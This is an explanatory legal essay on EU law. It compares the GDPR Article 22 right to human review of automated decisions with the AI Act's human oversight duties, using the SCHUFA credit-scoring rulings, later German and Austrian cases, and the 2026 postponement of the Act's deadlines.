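# Individual review rights and system-level human oversight duties in EU law

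## The two laws and the question put to them

Two European Union laws protect the role of human judgment in automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people made solely by machines. Where it allows such decisions, it usually lets the person affected ask for a human review. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use those systems to assign competent people to do so. Both laws are EU regulations, so they bind companies and public bodies in all 27 member states directly, without national laws to implement them.

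### The GDPR: personal data and individual rights

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable person, such as a loan application or the credit score a bank computes from it. People have rights over data about them, including the rights to see it, demand corrections and object to some uses. The **controller**, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data, must have a legal ground for each use, keep the data secure and be able to demonstrate compliance to a national data protection authority. The law applies in much the same way whatever technology is used, so a bank that rejects applicants with a spreadsheet formula is as much a controller as one that uses a neural network.

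Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a right not to be subject to what the literature calls an **automated decision**, meaning one that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) give two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Under the three exceptions, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, a controller may take an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

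Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision (third paragraph of the article, as reprinted in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). Together, these entitlements make up the **individual review right**. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must lay down suitable safeguards, so what the person can demand depends on its wording.

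The scope of Article 22 depends heavily on rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, above all its 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency's scores. *SCHUFA* was a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, when a national court is unsure how to interpret EU law that it must apply, it suspends its case and sends a question to the Court of Justice. The Court interprets the law but does not find the facts or decide who wins. The national court must follow that interpretation when it decides the case, and courts in other member states also treat it as authoritative. The AI Act's rules on human oversight have no such case law yet because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

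### The AI Act: product safety, extended to fundamental rights

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is modelled on the EU's product-safety laws, which govern goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer must meet certain requirements before selling a product, often by following technical standards written by European standards bodies. The product is checked against the requirements in a conformity assessment and then carries the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities police what is on sale. The AI Act uses nearly all of these elements, and its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Article 1, reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists the functioning of that market first among the Act's purposes, which also include a high level of protection for health, safety and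 fundamental rights.

Fundamental rights are an unusual concern for safety law. An engineer can test whether a child could choke on a toy, but a recruitment system can work exactly as its maker specified and still discriminate against women. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, therefore separates high-risk systems into those in products that safety law already covers and stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, that mainly threaten fundamental rights.

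Two roles matter most, and the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines both:

- A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.
- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

If a bank buys a scoring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank is normally also a controller under the GDPR, since it decides why and how to process its applicants' data. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

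The Act's heaviest duties concern **high-risk systems**. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* defines two categories of these. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

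An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, and must document it and register the system. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, as the GDPR defines it, means evaluating personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or reliability by automated means. Credit scoring is profiling, so the provider of a credit-scoring system cannot avoid the classification by arguing that the score is merely preparatory. For other systems the boundary is less settled. The Commission was required to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft when it consulted the public on them that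 summer.

Two features of this design limit what the Act can do for human judgment. First, for most Annex III uses, including credit and recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Second, most AI falls outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an estimate, from the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. An office can delegate much of its thinking to these systems.

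### Who owes human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, headed "Human oversight", binds providers, though it is commonly misread as a duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 16(a), in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, providers must ensure that their high-risk systems meet the requirements of that part of the Act. The deployer's duty is in Article 26(2), which, in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

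The mistake is understandable, because Article 14 lets the provider meet part of the requirement by specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. For remote biometric identification, those measures must also ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until two competent people have verified it. The general rule still has practical consequences. Suppose a software firm supplies a scoring system with clear explanations and an easy way to reject a score, and a bank then assigns an untrained clerk to oversee it. The firm may have done all that Article 14 requires, while the bank has broken Article 26. Both articles impose an **oversight duty**, a duty to make a high-risk system overseeable or to have competent people oversee it. Unlike the individual review right, an oversight duty exists whether or not anybody complains.

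Article 14 also puts the term **automation bias** into EU law. It means the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as when a loan officer who has seen a low score stops looking for reasons to lend. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to stay aware of this tendency, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether they resist it.

### What applies now

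Article 22 of the GDPR applies today, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet. For Annex III uses, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It was published nine days before that date and has been in force since 27 July 2026. In its recitals, the legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The Act's general application date did not change, as *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a chart by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows.

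| Rule | Applies from | Date before the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | same |
| AI Act: definitions, most prohibitions, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | same |
| AI Act: transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | same |
| AI Act: oversight duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: oversight duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

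Until December 2027, the closest the AI Act comes to a general duty on staff competence is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the amendment weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. But the amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. These guidelines may eventually give deployers a clearer idea of what competent oversight involves.

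Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers as well as providers. So if a software firm first sells a credit-scoring system in October 2027, a private bank that uses it has no oversight duty under Article 26 unless the design later changes significantly. Recital 39 widens the exemption by applying it to a system's type and model rather than to each individual copy, so another bank that buys the same model in 2030 would also be exempt.

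For private users the exemption has no end date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* confirms in its comparison of the old and new wording. The Act's outright prohibitions apply to every system regardless of age. Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although different parts of that chapter start on different dates. The recital refers instead to the date on which the relevant high-risk provisions begin to apply, which is the sensible reading. Neither text settles whether retraining a scoring model on fresh data counts as a significant change of design, which matters a great deal to a lender that retrains every few months.

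The amendment also narrowed the oversight duties for physical products. It moved machinery into a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not directly apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, but the provisions it has to reflect there include Article 14 and not Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to build AI-controlled machines that people can oversee, but the AI Act will not require the factories that run them to assign anyone to do so. For other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 itself where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

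None of this affects the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended, preserves the data protection rules, so a bank may have to comply with both laws for the same loan decision once the oversight duties begin. Article 22 of the GDPR also has no exemption for old systems, and in private lending and hiring it may remain for years the only one of the two protections that covers a model marketed before the deadline. The Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, but the July 2026 regulation did not include that proposal.

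Suppose both laws apply in full and everyone obeys them, so that every automated decision is lawful and a human properly examines every case when review is requested. Could the people in a bank or a welfare office still suffer a **cumulative loss of judgment**, deciding less and less for themselves, and less well, as delegated decisions accumulate? If so, does either law address it?

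## When a decision counts as automated after SCHUFA

The individual review right exists only where a decision counts as automated. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) interpreted Article 22(1) of the GDPR for the first time and derived three conditions from it (paragraph 43), all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, including profiling.
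3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Read literally, the second condition would exclude most lending and hiring decisions, since an employee usually makes the final choice. A bank could avoid Article 22 by placing a clerk between the score and the refusal letter. According to Noguera (2024), in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, companies understood the law this way before the ruling. The Court partly prevented this by holding that the score itself could be the decision, and it did not examine the clerk's role.

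### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness to banks and other businesses. Its score estimates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments, based on how a group of people with comparable characteristics behaved. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the company holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day.

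In July 2018 a woman known in the proceedings as OQ applied for a loan of €5,000 from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a scorecard made for TeamBank. The bank classed that score as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weighting as trade secrets, and said it only informed its clients, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order further disclosure, so OQ went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice in October 2021.

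SCHUFA's last argument mattered because the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA said it had made no decision, and TeamBank, which had made one, could not explain the logic because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### The Court's reasoning

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice read the word broadly (paragraphs 44 to 46), because Article 22(1) covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The result of a creditworthiness calculation can therefore be a decision, even though it is only a probability.

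The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph (47). SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated. The Court thus applied the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation of the score, not to what happened afterwards at the bank.

The Court relied mostly on the third condition (paragraphs 48 to 50). The Wiesbaden court had asked about a case in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score with such a determining role at the very least affects the applicant significantly. In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot remarks that the Court seems to have swapped two of the conditions, because whether the score determines if the applicant gets the loan would belong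 more naturally under "decision" than under "effects". The swap does not change the result, but it helps to explain why the Court never had to ask whether the bank's own decision was solely automated.

The Court also considered the alternative reading, in which the score is only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal is the only decision (paragraphs 61 to 63). Article 22 would then not apply to SCHUFA, although its score largely settled the outcome. OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision, and the bank generally could not supply it. Organisations could also avoid the law by splitting a decision between two companies.

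In paragraph 52, the Court settled an older dispute about whether Article 22(1) applies only when someone invokes it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) records that a minority of scholars thought it did, because the article is worded as a "right". The Court held that Article 22(1) contains a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person concerned objects. A controller therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it takes an automated decision. The only possible basis for an exception in OQ's case was paragraph 31 of the German data protection act, the Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG). The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation, and the Court left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

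OQ's case returned there and ended in late 2025. TeamBank had told the data protection authority that it requested the special SCHUFA score for every application, but that the score was one of many factors, including income checks, existing debts and its own internal measures. According to PPC Land, the court found this reliance on the score sufficient for Article 22 regardless of the other factors. A lender that commissions its own scorecard because the standard one is not predictive enough will give the result substantial weight. The court ordered the commissioner to act against SCHUFA, which must explain why OQ's data produced a score of 85.96%. The commissioner could still choose the enforcement measure, according to a digest of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce.

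### One decision judged by many

The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how banks treat a large group of applicants, but the Court of Justice used it to classify a single score, OQ's. The Court did not ask how long anyone at TeamBank had spent on her file or what else they had read. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, then each low score is an automated decision about the applicant, even if an employee studied the file carefully.

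The **unit of assessment** of any such rule is what the legal duty covers, which may be one decision, one system, one organisation or society. Article 22 protects a person against one decision, but in *SCHUFA* the evidence that brought the decision within Article 22 concerned a general practice. Evidence of a practice makes sense here because the file on a refused low-scoring applicant can look the same whether the loan officer followed the score blindly or agreed with it after some thought. The difference shows only across many files, because an officer who thinks independently will sometimes disagree with the score.

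A refusal rate close to 100% among people with low scores is strong evidence that banks rely on the scores, but it isn't proof. Low scores tend to go with heavy debts and missed payments, so a loan officer who never saw the scores might have refused most of the same people. The Court did not have to address this problem because it takes the facts of a preliminary reference from the national court. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), attributes the finding about the banks to the Wiesbaden court.

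A test based on lenders' practice also makes a score's legal status depend on how each lender uses it. Genicot points out that the same score may be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone, but only a piece of information at a bank that weighs it with other factors. The credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know how every future client will use the score. Genicot suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions. He cites the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors behind them regardless of how lenders use the scores.

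### How strong is "strongly"?

The phrase "draws strongly" in the English text of the ruling is slightly misleading because it suggests heavy use. In German, the language of the case, the contract must depend on the score "maßgeblich", which can mean either decisively or substantially. The French version of the question has "de manière déterminante" (in a determining way), and the English judgment itself switches to "determining role" in paragraph 50. A lender that reads every score attentively does not meet the test unless its decisions also tend to depend on the scores.

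Commentators disagree about how much more the test requires:

- De Cooman and Dejaer (2024), in *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA (C-634/21)*, take the strictest view. They read the ruling as covering a lender that relies exclusively or almost exclusively on the score.
- MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* presents the test as wider. The score must play a determining role, but other factors may contribute.
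- Mike goes furthest and would include intermediate outputs that "materially shape" what happens later.
- Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, considers it unresolved when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could demonstrate that in practice.

The second view has the best support. The near-exclusive reading matches the facts the Wiesbaden court reported, but the Court of Justice's answer does not require exclusivity, and the final Wiesbaden judgment applied Article 22 to a bank that used several other factors. The problem with Mike's formula is that a factor can materially shape a decision without determining it, as a former employer's reference can in hiring. The same is true of many scores.

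### When an employee signs off

Under *SCHUFA*, a credit agency's score is an automated decision where the lender nearly always follows it, even if an employee of the lender signs the refusal. The Court set no standard for that employee's review. The judgment is often cited against token human involvement, where an employee approves whatever the machine proposes, and Mike reads it as requiring any human in the process to evaluate the output. But the paragraphs cited for this (54 and 66) concern the safeguards a controller owes once a decision is already automated.

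In the remaining two-party case, an employer screens applicants with its own software and a recruiter confirms each rejection. There is no outside agency to which the decision could be attributed, so whether it counts as automated depends on whether the recruiter has a real part in it. National data protection authorities had dealt with this question before *SCHUFA*, and Mike collects several of their decisions.

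In 2021 the Portuguese authority examined a university's plan to use exam-monitoring software that analysed webcam footage and scored how likely each student was to have cheated. The university argued that the process fell outside Article 22 because professors would decide whether to investigate. The authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for departing from them, so they were likely to confirm the system's output routinely.

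The Spanish authority reached the opposite result for Caixabank in 2021, because the bank's employees exercised independent judgment on individual credit and pricing decisions after seeing customers' profiles. It reached the same conclusion in 2022 for the dating app Grindr, where employees analysed automated signals before they removed content or blocked accounts. Mike doubts that the Grindr reasoning would hold at a scale of millions of items a day, when nobody has time to form an independent view.

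Because these authorities looked at the conditions of review, they could assess a system before it had produced any decisions. The Portuguese case, for example, concerned software that the university had only proposed to use. The legal scholar Sarra, whom Mike cites, proposes a stricter rule, under which a decision is solely automated unless the controller can show that a person intervened in that specific case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this rule would treat a decision as automated whenever a reviewer carefully confirmed a correct score, but it would place the burden of proof on the controller, which holds the records.

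### Hard cases

Suppose 1,000 applicants to a bank score below its threshold, and a loan officer reviews each file. The **override rate** is the share of a system's outputs that its human users reject or change. If it is 2%, the officer refuses 980 applicants and approves 20. A low score then leads to refusal in "almost all cases", and Article 22 applies on any of the readings above.

At an override rate of 20%, the officer refuses 800 applicants, and the readings give different results. The score still determines the outcome in four cases out of five, which fits "determining role" quite well, but the bank no longer relies on it almost exclusively. It also matters who received the 200 approvals. If they all went to existing customers under an internal rule, every new customer with a low score was certain to be refused, and the override rate for that group was zero. *SCHUFA* does not specify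 whether a court should calculate the rate across all of a bank's lending, one loan product or one type of applicant.

If the bank refuses 50% of low scorers, a low score predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss, and it is hard to say that the score determines the decision. The score may still do serious harm. If the bank refuses only 5% of high scorers, low scorers are ten times as likely to be refused. Some of the 500 people refused may also have had an officer who looked only at the score. A test based on the bank's general practice would miss them, while a test based on the individual file would include them if they could prove how the officer decided.

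No court has set a numerical threshold, and a threshold would be easy to game. A bank could tell its officers to approve one low scorer in five at random, which would raise the override rate to 20% without anyone exercising judgment.

**A score can decide refusals without deciding approvals.** Many lenders automatically reject applicants below a cut-off and examine the rest. The finding in *SCHUFA* was that an insufficient score led to refusal, and nothing in it suggests that a good score secured a loan. That is enough for Article 22 to apply to the refused applicant. A bank can therefore use one score to make automated decisions about applicants below the cut-off while its staff decide on those above it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of German case law, warns lenders that using a score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering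 Article 22. Even a very simple rule can trigger it. Mike reports that in 2019 the Finnish authority applied Article 22 to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had automatically excluded credit applicants based on an age limit.

A bank may combine an agency's credit score with its own affordability score and a fraud score from a third company. If failing any one of them means rejection, each score is decisive for the people who fail it. If software instead averages the three, a low credit score might lead to refusal in only 60% of cases, and the agency can argue that its score did not determine the outcome. When no employee intervenes, Article 22 applies directly to the bank, because the average is the bank's own automated decision. But the applicant still cannot learn from the bank how the agency calculated its score, which is the gap in protection that concerned the Court in SCHUFA.

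The final Wiesbaden judgment weighs against the agency's argument, since TeamBank also fed the SCHUFA score into a larger evaluation. Before *SCHUFA*, the scholars Binns and Veale had noted that when profiling has several stages, it is unclear where the decision lies and whether to judge significance stage by stage or by the combined effect. Mike argues for the combined effect, so that a series of individually minor automated steps could together amount to an automated decision. This would fit the Court's concern about circumvention, but *SCHUFA* involved a single score from a single agency and did not go that far. Even on Mike's view, the steps must add up to an effect on one person, so minor steps that each affect a different person could not be combined.

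### The problem of proof in the German courts

After the ruling, many people in Germany sued SCHUFA for damages or for an end to automated scoring. The outcomes depended almost entirely on how they could show that a lender had relied on the score, and the courts disagreed about this. PayTechLaw documents their disagreement over the first two years. The last row of the table gives the answer of Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof).

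| Court | What it accepted or required as evidence of reliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that scores determine decisions | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Commercial use of the score and letters from banks | Ban and €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | A rebuttable presumption from SCHUFA's market position, plus specific loan refusals | €3,000 for several violations |
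| Higher Regional Courts of Munich and Nuremberg, 2025 | Specific proof that the score determined a particular decision | Claimants failed |
| Federal Court of Justice, October 2026 | A refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score | Cases returned to the lower court |

The first-instance courts mostly accepted evidence about the market as a whole. The Bayreuth court, for instance, thought it highly unusual for automated mass lenders to approve an applicant with a negative SCHUFA result. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that in a case from Bremen, the regional court awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to rent a home or obtain insurance because of his score.

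The higher courts required evidence about the individual claimant. In OLG München's *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), a notice of intent to dismiss an appeal, the Munich judges stressed that the claimant had not named any decision in which his score had been decisive. They asked whether the decision-maker still has a choice, or whether considerations other than the score can influence the result. Another panel of the same court, in OLG München (2025), also required a specific decision that rested wholly or mainly on the score. *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a ruling in Bavaria's case-law database, expressly rejects the Leipzig approach and holds that an abstract danger of the score influencing a decision is not enough.

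The Munich judges also questioned the factual basis of *SCHUFA*. German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and collateral when they assess a consumer's creditworthiness, so the judges found it very doubtful that a low score determines even most credit decisions. But a legal duty to consider other factors does not show that lenders give them any weight, and PayTechLaw notes that the statutes leave room for discretion, especially with very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers. The judges' stronger argument was that the Court of Justice had never examined how lenders behave. It had accepted Wiesbaden's finding, which concerned only consumer credit.

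But consumers would find the Munich standard nearly impossible to meet, because the record of how the bank used the score is in the bank's files, which the applicant cannot see. The standard also fits poorly with paragraph 52 of *SCHUFA*, under which the prohibition applies without anyone having to invoke it. That does little for people who must first prove facts known only to others.

The Federal Court of Justice eased this burden on 21 October 2026. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), by the lawyer Beata Hubrig, calls the court's solution a "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal follows immediately, the courts presume that the score caused the refusal, and the other side must show otherwise. The legal criterion did not change. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) summarises it as whether the company made its decision depend mainly on the score.

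The claimants had sought fuller explanations of their scores but did not win outright. The Dresden court that had ruled in their favour must now rehear all four cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now. Hubrig criticises the ruling for giving people a right to a deeper explanation only after a score has harmed them.

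The presumption lets an applicant rely on the timing of one decision instead of evidence about many. Timing is weaker evidence, because a refusal can follow a score without resulting from it, but an applicant can prove the timing with two dated letters. The strongest evidence in rebuttal would be the lender's record of how often, and why, its staff approve people with low scores. SCHUFA, the defendant in these cases, would have to obtain that record from its clients.

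Austrian authorities and courts have faced the same issue. The data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), dealt with an Article 22 complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, brought with the help of the privacy organisation noyb. PPC Land lists a September 2025 decision by the authority that automated credit scoring was unlawful. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered an appeal on whether the right to an explanation requires a specific automated decision. The appellant asked sarcastically whether possibly contributing to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time" was enough.

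German legislators have since changed the consequences of meeting the test. A new paragraph 37a of the BDSG has governed scoring since 20 November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the consumer federation vzbv, describes it as the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. In a submission to the Bundestag's lobby register, vzbv had also proposed that the law treat credit scores as decisive in principle for every company that uses them, so that consumers would not have to argue about whether a company relied on the score. If the new provision is a valid exception under EU law, an agency may score people automatically even where lenders rely strongly on the result. A refused applicant would then invoke *SCHUFA* more to obtain human review than to stop the scoring.

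## What a person can obtain through human review

A controller that takes an automated decision must rely on one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR, and the exception it chooses affects what the person can demand afterwards.

### Contract, statute or consent

The main guidance on when an automated decision is necessary for a contract is still the 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the national data protection authorities. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without software. The employer must also be able to show that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. A firm with thirty applicants would struggle to show this, because a manager can read thirty CVs in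 an afternoon.

EU or national law may also authorise automated decisions, for instance to detect fraud or tax evasion. That law must provide its own safeguards. In *SCHUFA* (paragraph 66), the Court of Justice relied on recital 71 to hold that these must include at least human intervention and the chance to state a view and contest the decision. The legislature can still design its own review procedure within those limits.

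Explicit consent is the weakest of the three bases in lending and hiring. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who cannot get a loan without consenting has little choice. A lender that wants to rely on consent should therefore offer a human decision to anyone who declines the automated one.

Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. An automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. A life insurer that prices policies automatically from medical records, for example, cannot rely on contractual necessity alone.

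If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful even if the controller offers a perfect review. The person can then complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage.

### What the reviewer needs

Article 22(3), the source of the individual review right, does not define human intervention. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision. The reviewer must also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has sent in.

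Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because of an unpaid phone bill, and the applicant writes that the bill belongs to someone with the same name. A loan officer who can see the file and approve loans checks the date of birth on the bill and reverses the refusal. If the applicant instead reaches a call-centre employee who can only run the software again on the same data, the result will be the same, and no human will have reviewed the decision.

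The reviewer also needs time and some independence from the automated result, although neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a standard for either. An officer with three minutes per file cannot assess it thoroughly, and one who sees the score first is open to automation bias. A bank could reduce this bias by having reviewers read the file and note a provisional view before they see the score, but Article 22 does not require it to do so.

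In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence of such conditions in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions. The court considered their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. The dispute was over whether the decisions were automated, but a court could ask for the same evidence when a person complains of a sham review.

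A review that confirms the refusal is harder to judge. The reviewer may have studied the file and agreed with the software, or may not have opened it. The applicant gets the same letter in both cases unless the bank gives reasons, and Article 22(3) does not expressly require reasons for the outcome of a review. The best sign of a genuine review is a reply that addresses the applicant's own points.

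The controller must report what it has done about the request within one month, which it can extend by two more if the request is complex. The original decision stands in the meantime, so a tenant refused because of a score may win the review after the landlord has let the flat to someone else. If the request succeeds, a human decides again, but Article 22 does not give the person a right to the loan, job or flat.

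*SCHUFA* creates a further difficulty, because the controller that took the automated decision must provide the human intervention. Where a credit agency's score is that decision, the applicant must ask the agency for the review. OQ may need a SCHUFA employee to correct her score and a TeamBank employee to lend her €5,000, since neither can do the other's part. Article 22 gives her a claim against the bank only if the bank has itself taken an automated decision.

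### The right to know why

An applicant who does not know why the software refused her can hardly tell a reviewer what it got wrong. Three other provisions entitle people to an explanation, and one of them adds a second right of review:

| Right | Who can invoke it | Against whom | What success brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Anyone subject to an automated decision under the contract or consent exception | The controller that took the decision | A human reconsiders the decision |
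| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone subject to an automated decision, under any exception | The controller that took the decision | An explanation of how their data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
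| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision |

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed CK as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that the agency had to explain the logic or give proper reasons for not doing so. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna authorities considered that the agency had already supplied enough information. The Vienna Administrative Court then asked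 the Court of Justice how much information the agency had to provide.

The Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

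With such an explanation, OQ might learn that her score would have been three points higher if she had held her bank account five years longer (the figures are invented). She could then tell a reviewer that she had recently moved to Germany and had a long record with a bank abroad. The Court likewise held that the explanation must enable the person to use the rights to state a view and contest the decision.

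An applicant can learn from this kind of explanation which facts would have changed the result, but not whether the model gives those facts the right weight. If frequent moves lower the score, she can show that she moved only once, or that she moved for work. To show that frequent moves do not predict default well, she would need data about other borrowers, which the explanation does not have to include.

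Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did against OQ. The Court still allows that defence, but a controller that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot, as Austria's did, exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that insists on secrecy can still delay the applicant by forcing her into a formal procedure before she learns anything.

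Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this explanation only if the decision counts as automated, so the German claimants who failed to prove that a lender had relied on their score could not demand it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant after reading an AI-generated ranking, the applicant can ask the employer what part the ranking played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers all the areas in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence for automated decisions.

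It is unclear how much the system must have contributed to the decision. The article requires a decision taken "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If a recruiter glanced at the ranking but chose mostly based on interviews, the article arguably applies, although the recital suggests otherwise.

Article 86 entitles people to an explanation but not to a review. The rejected job applicant may learn that the system marked her down for a two-year gap in her CV, but she cannot use the AI Act to make the recruiter reconsider. She would have to use the explanation elsewhere, for example in a discrimination claim if the gap was maternity leave. Enforcement is also weaker than under the GDPR. The AI Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for deployers that breach Article 26 but not for breaches of Article 86, so penalties for those depend on national law.

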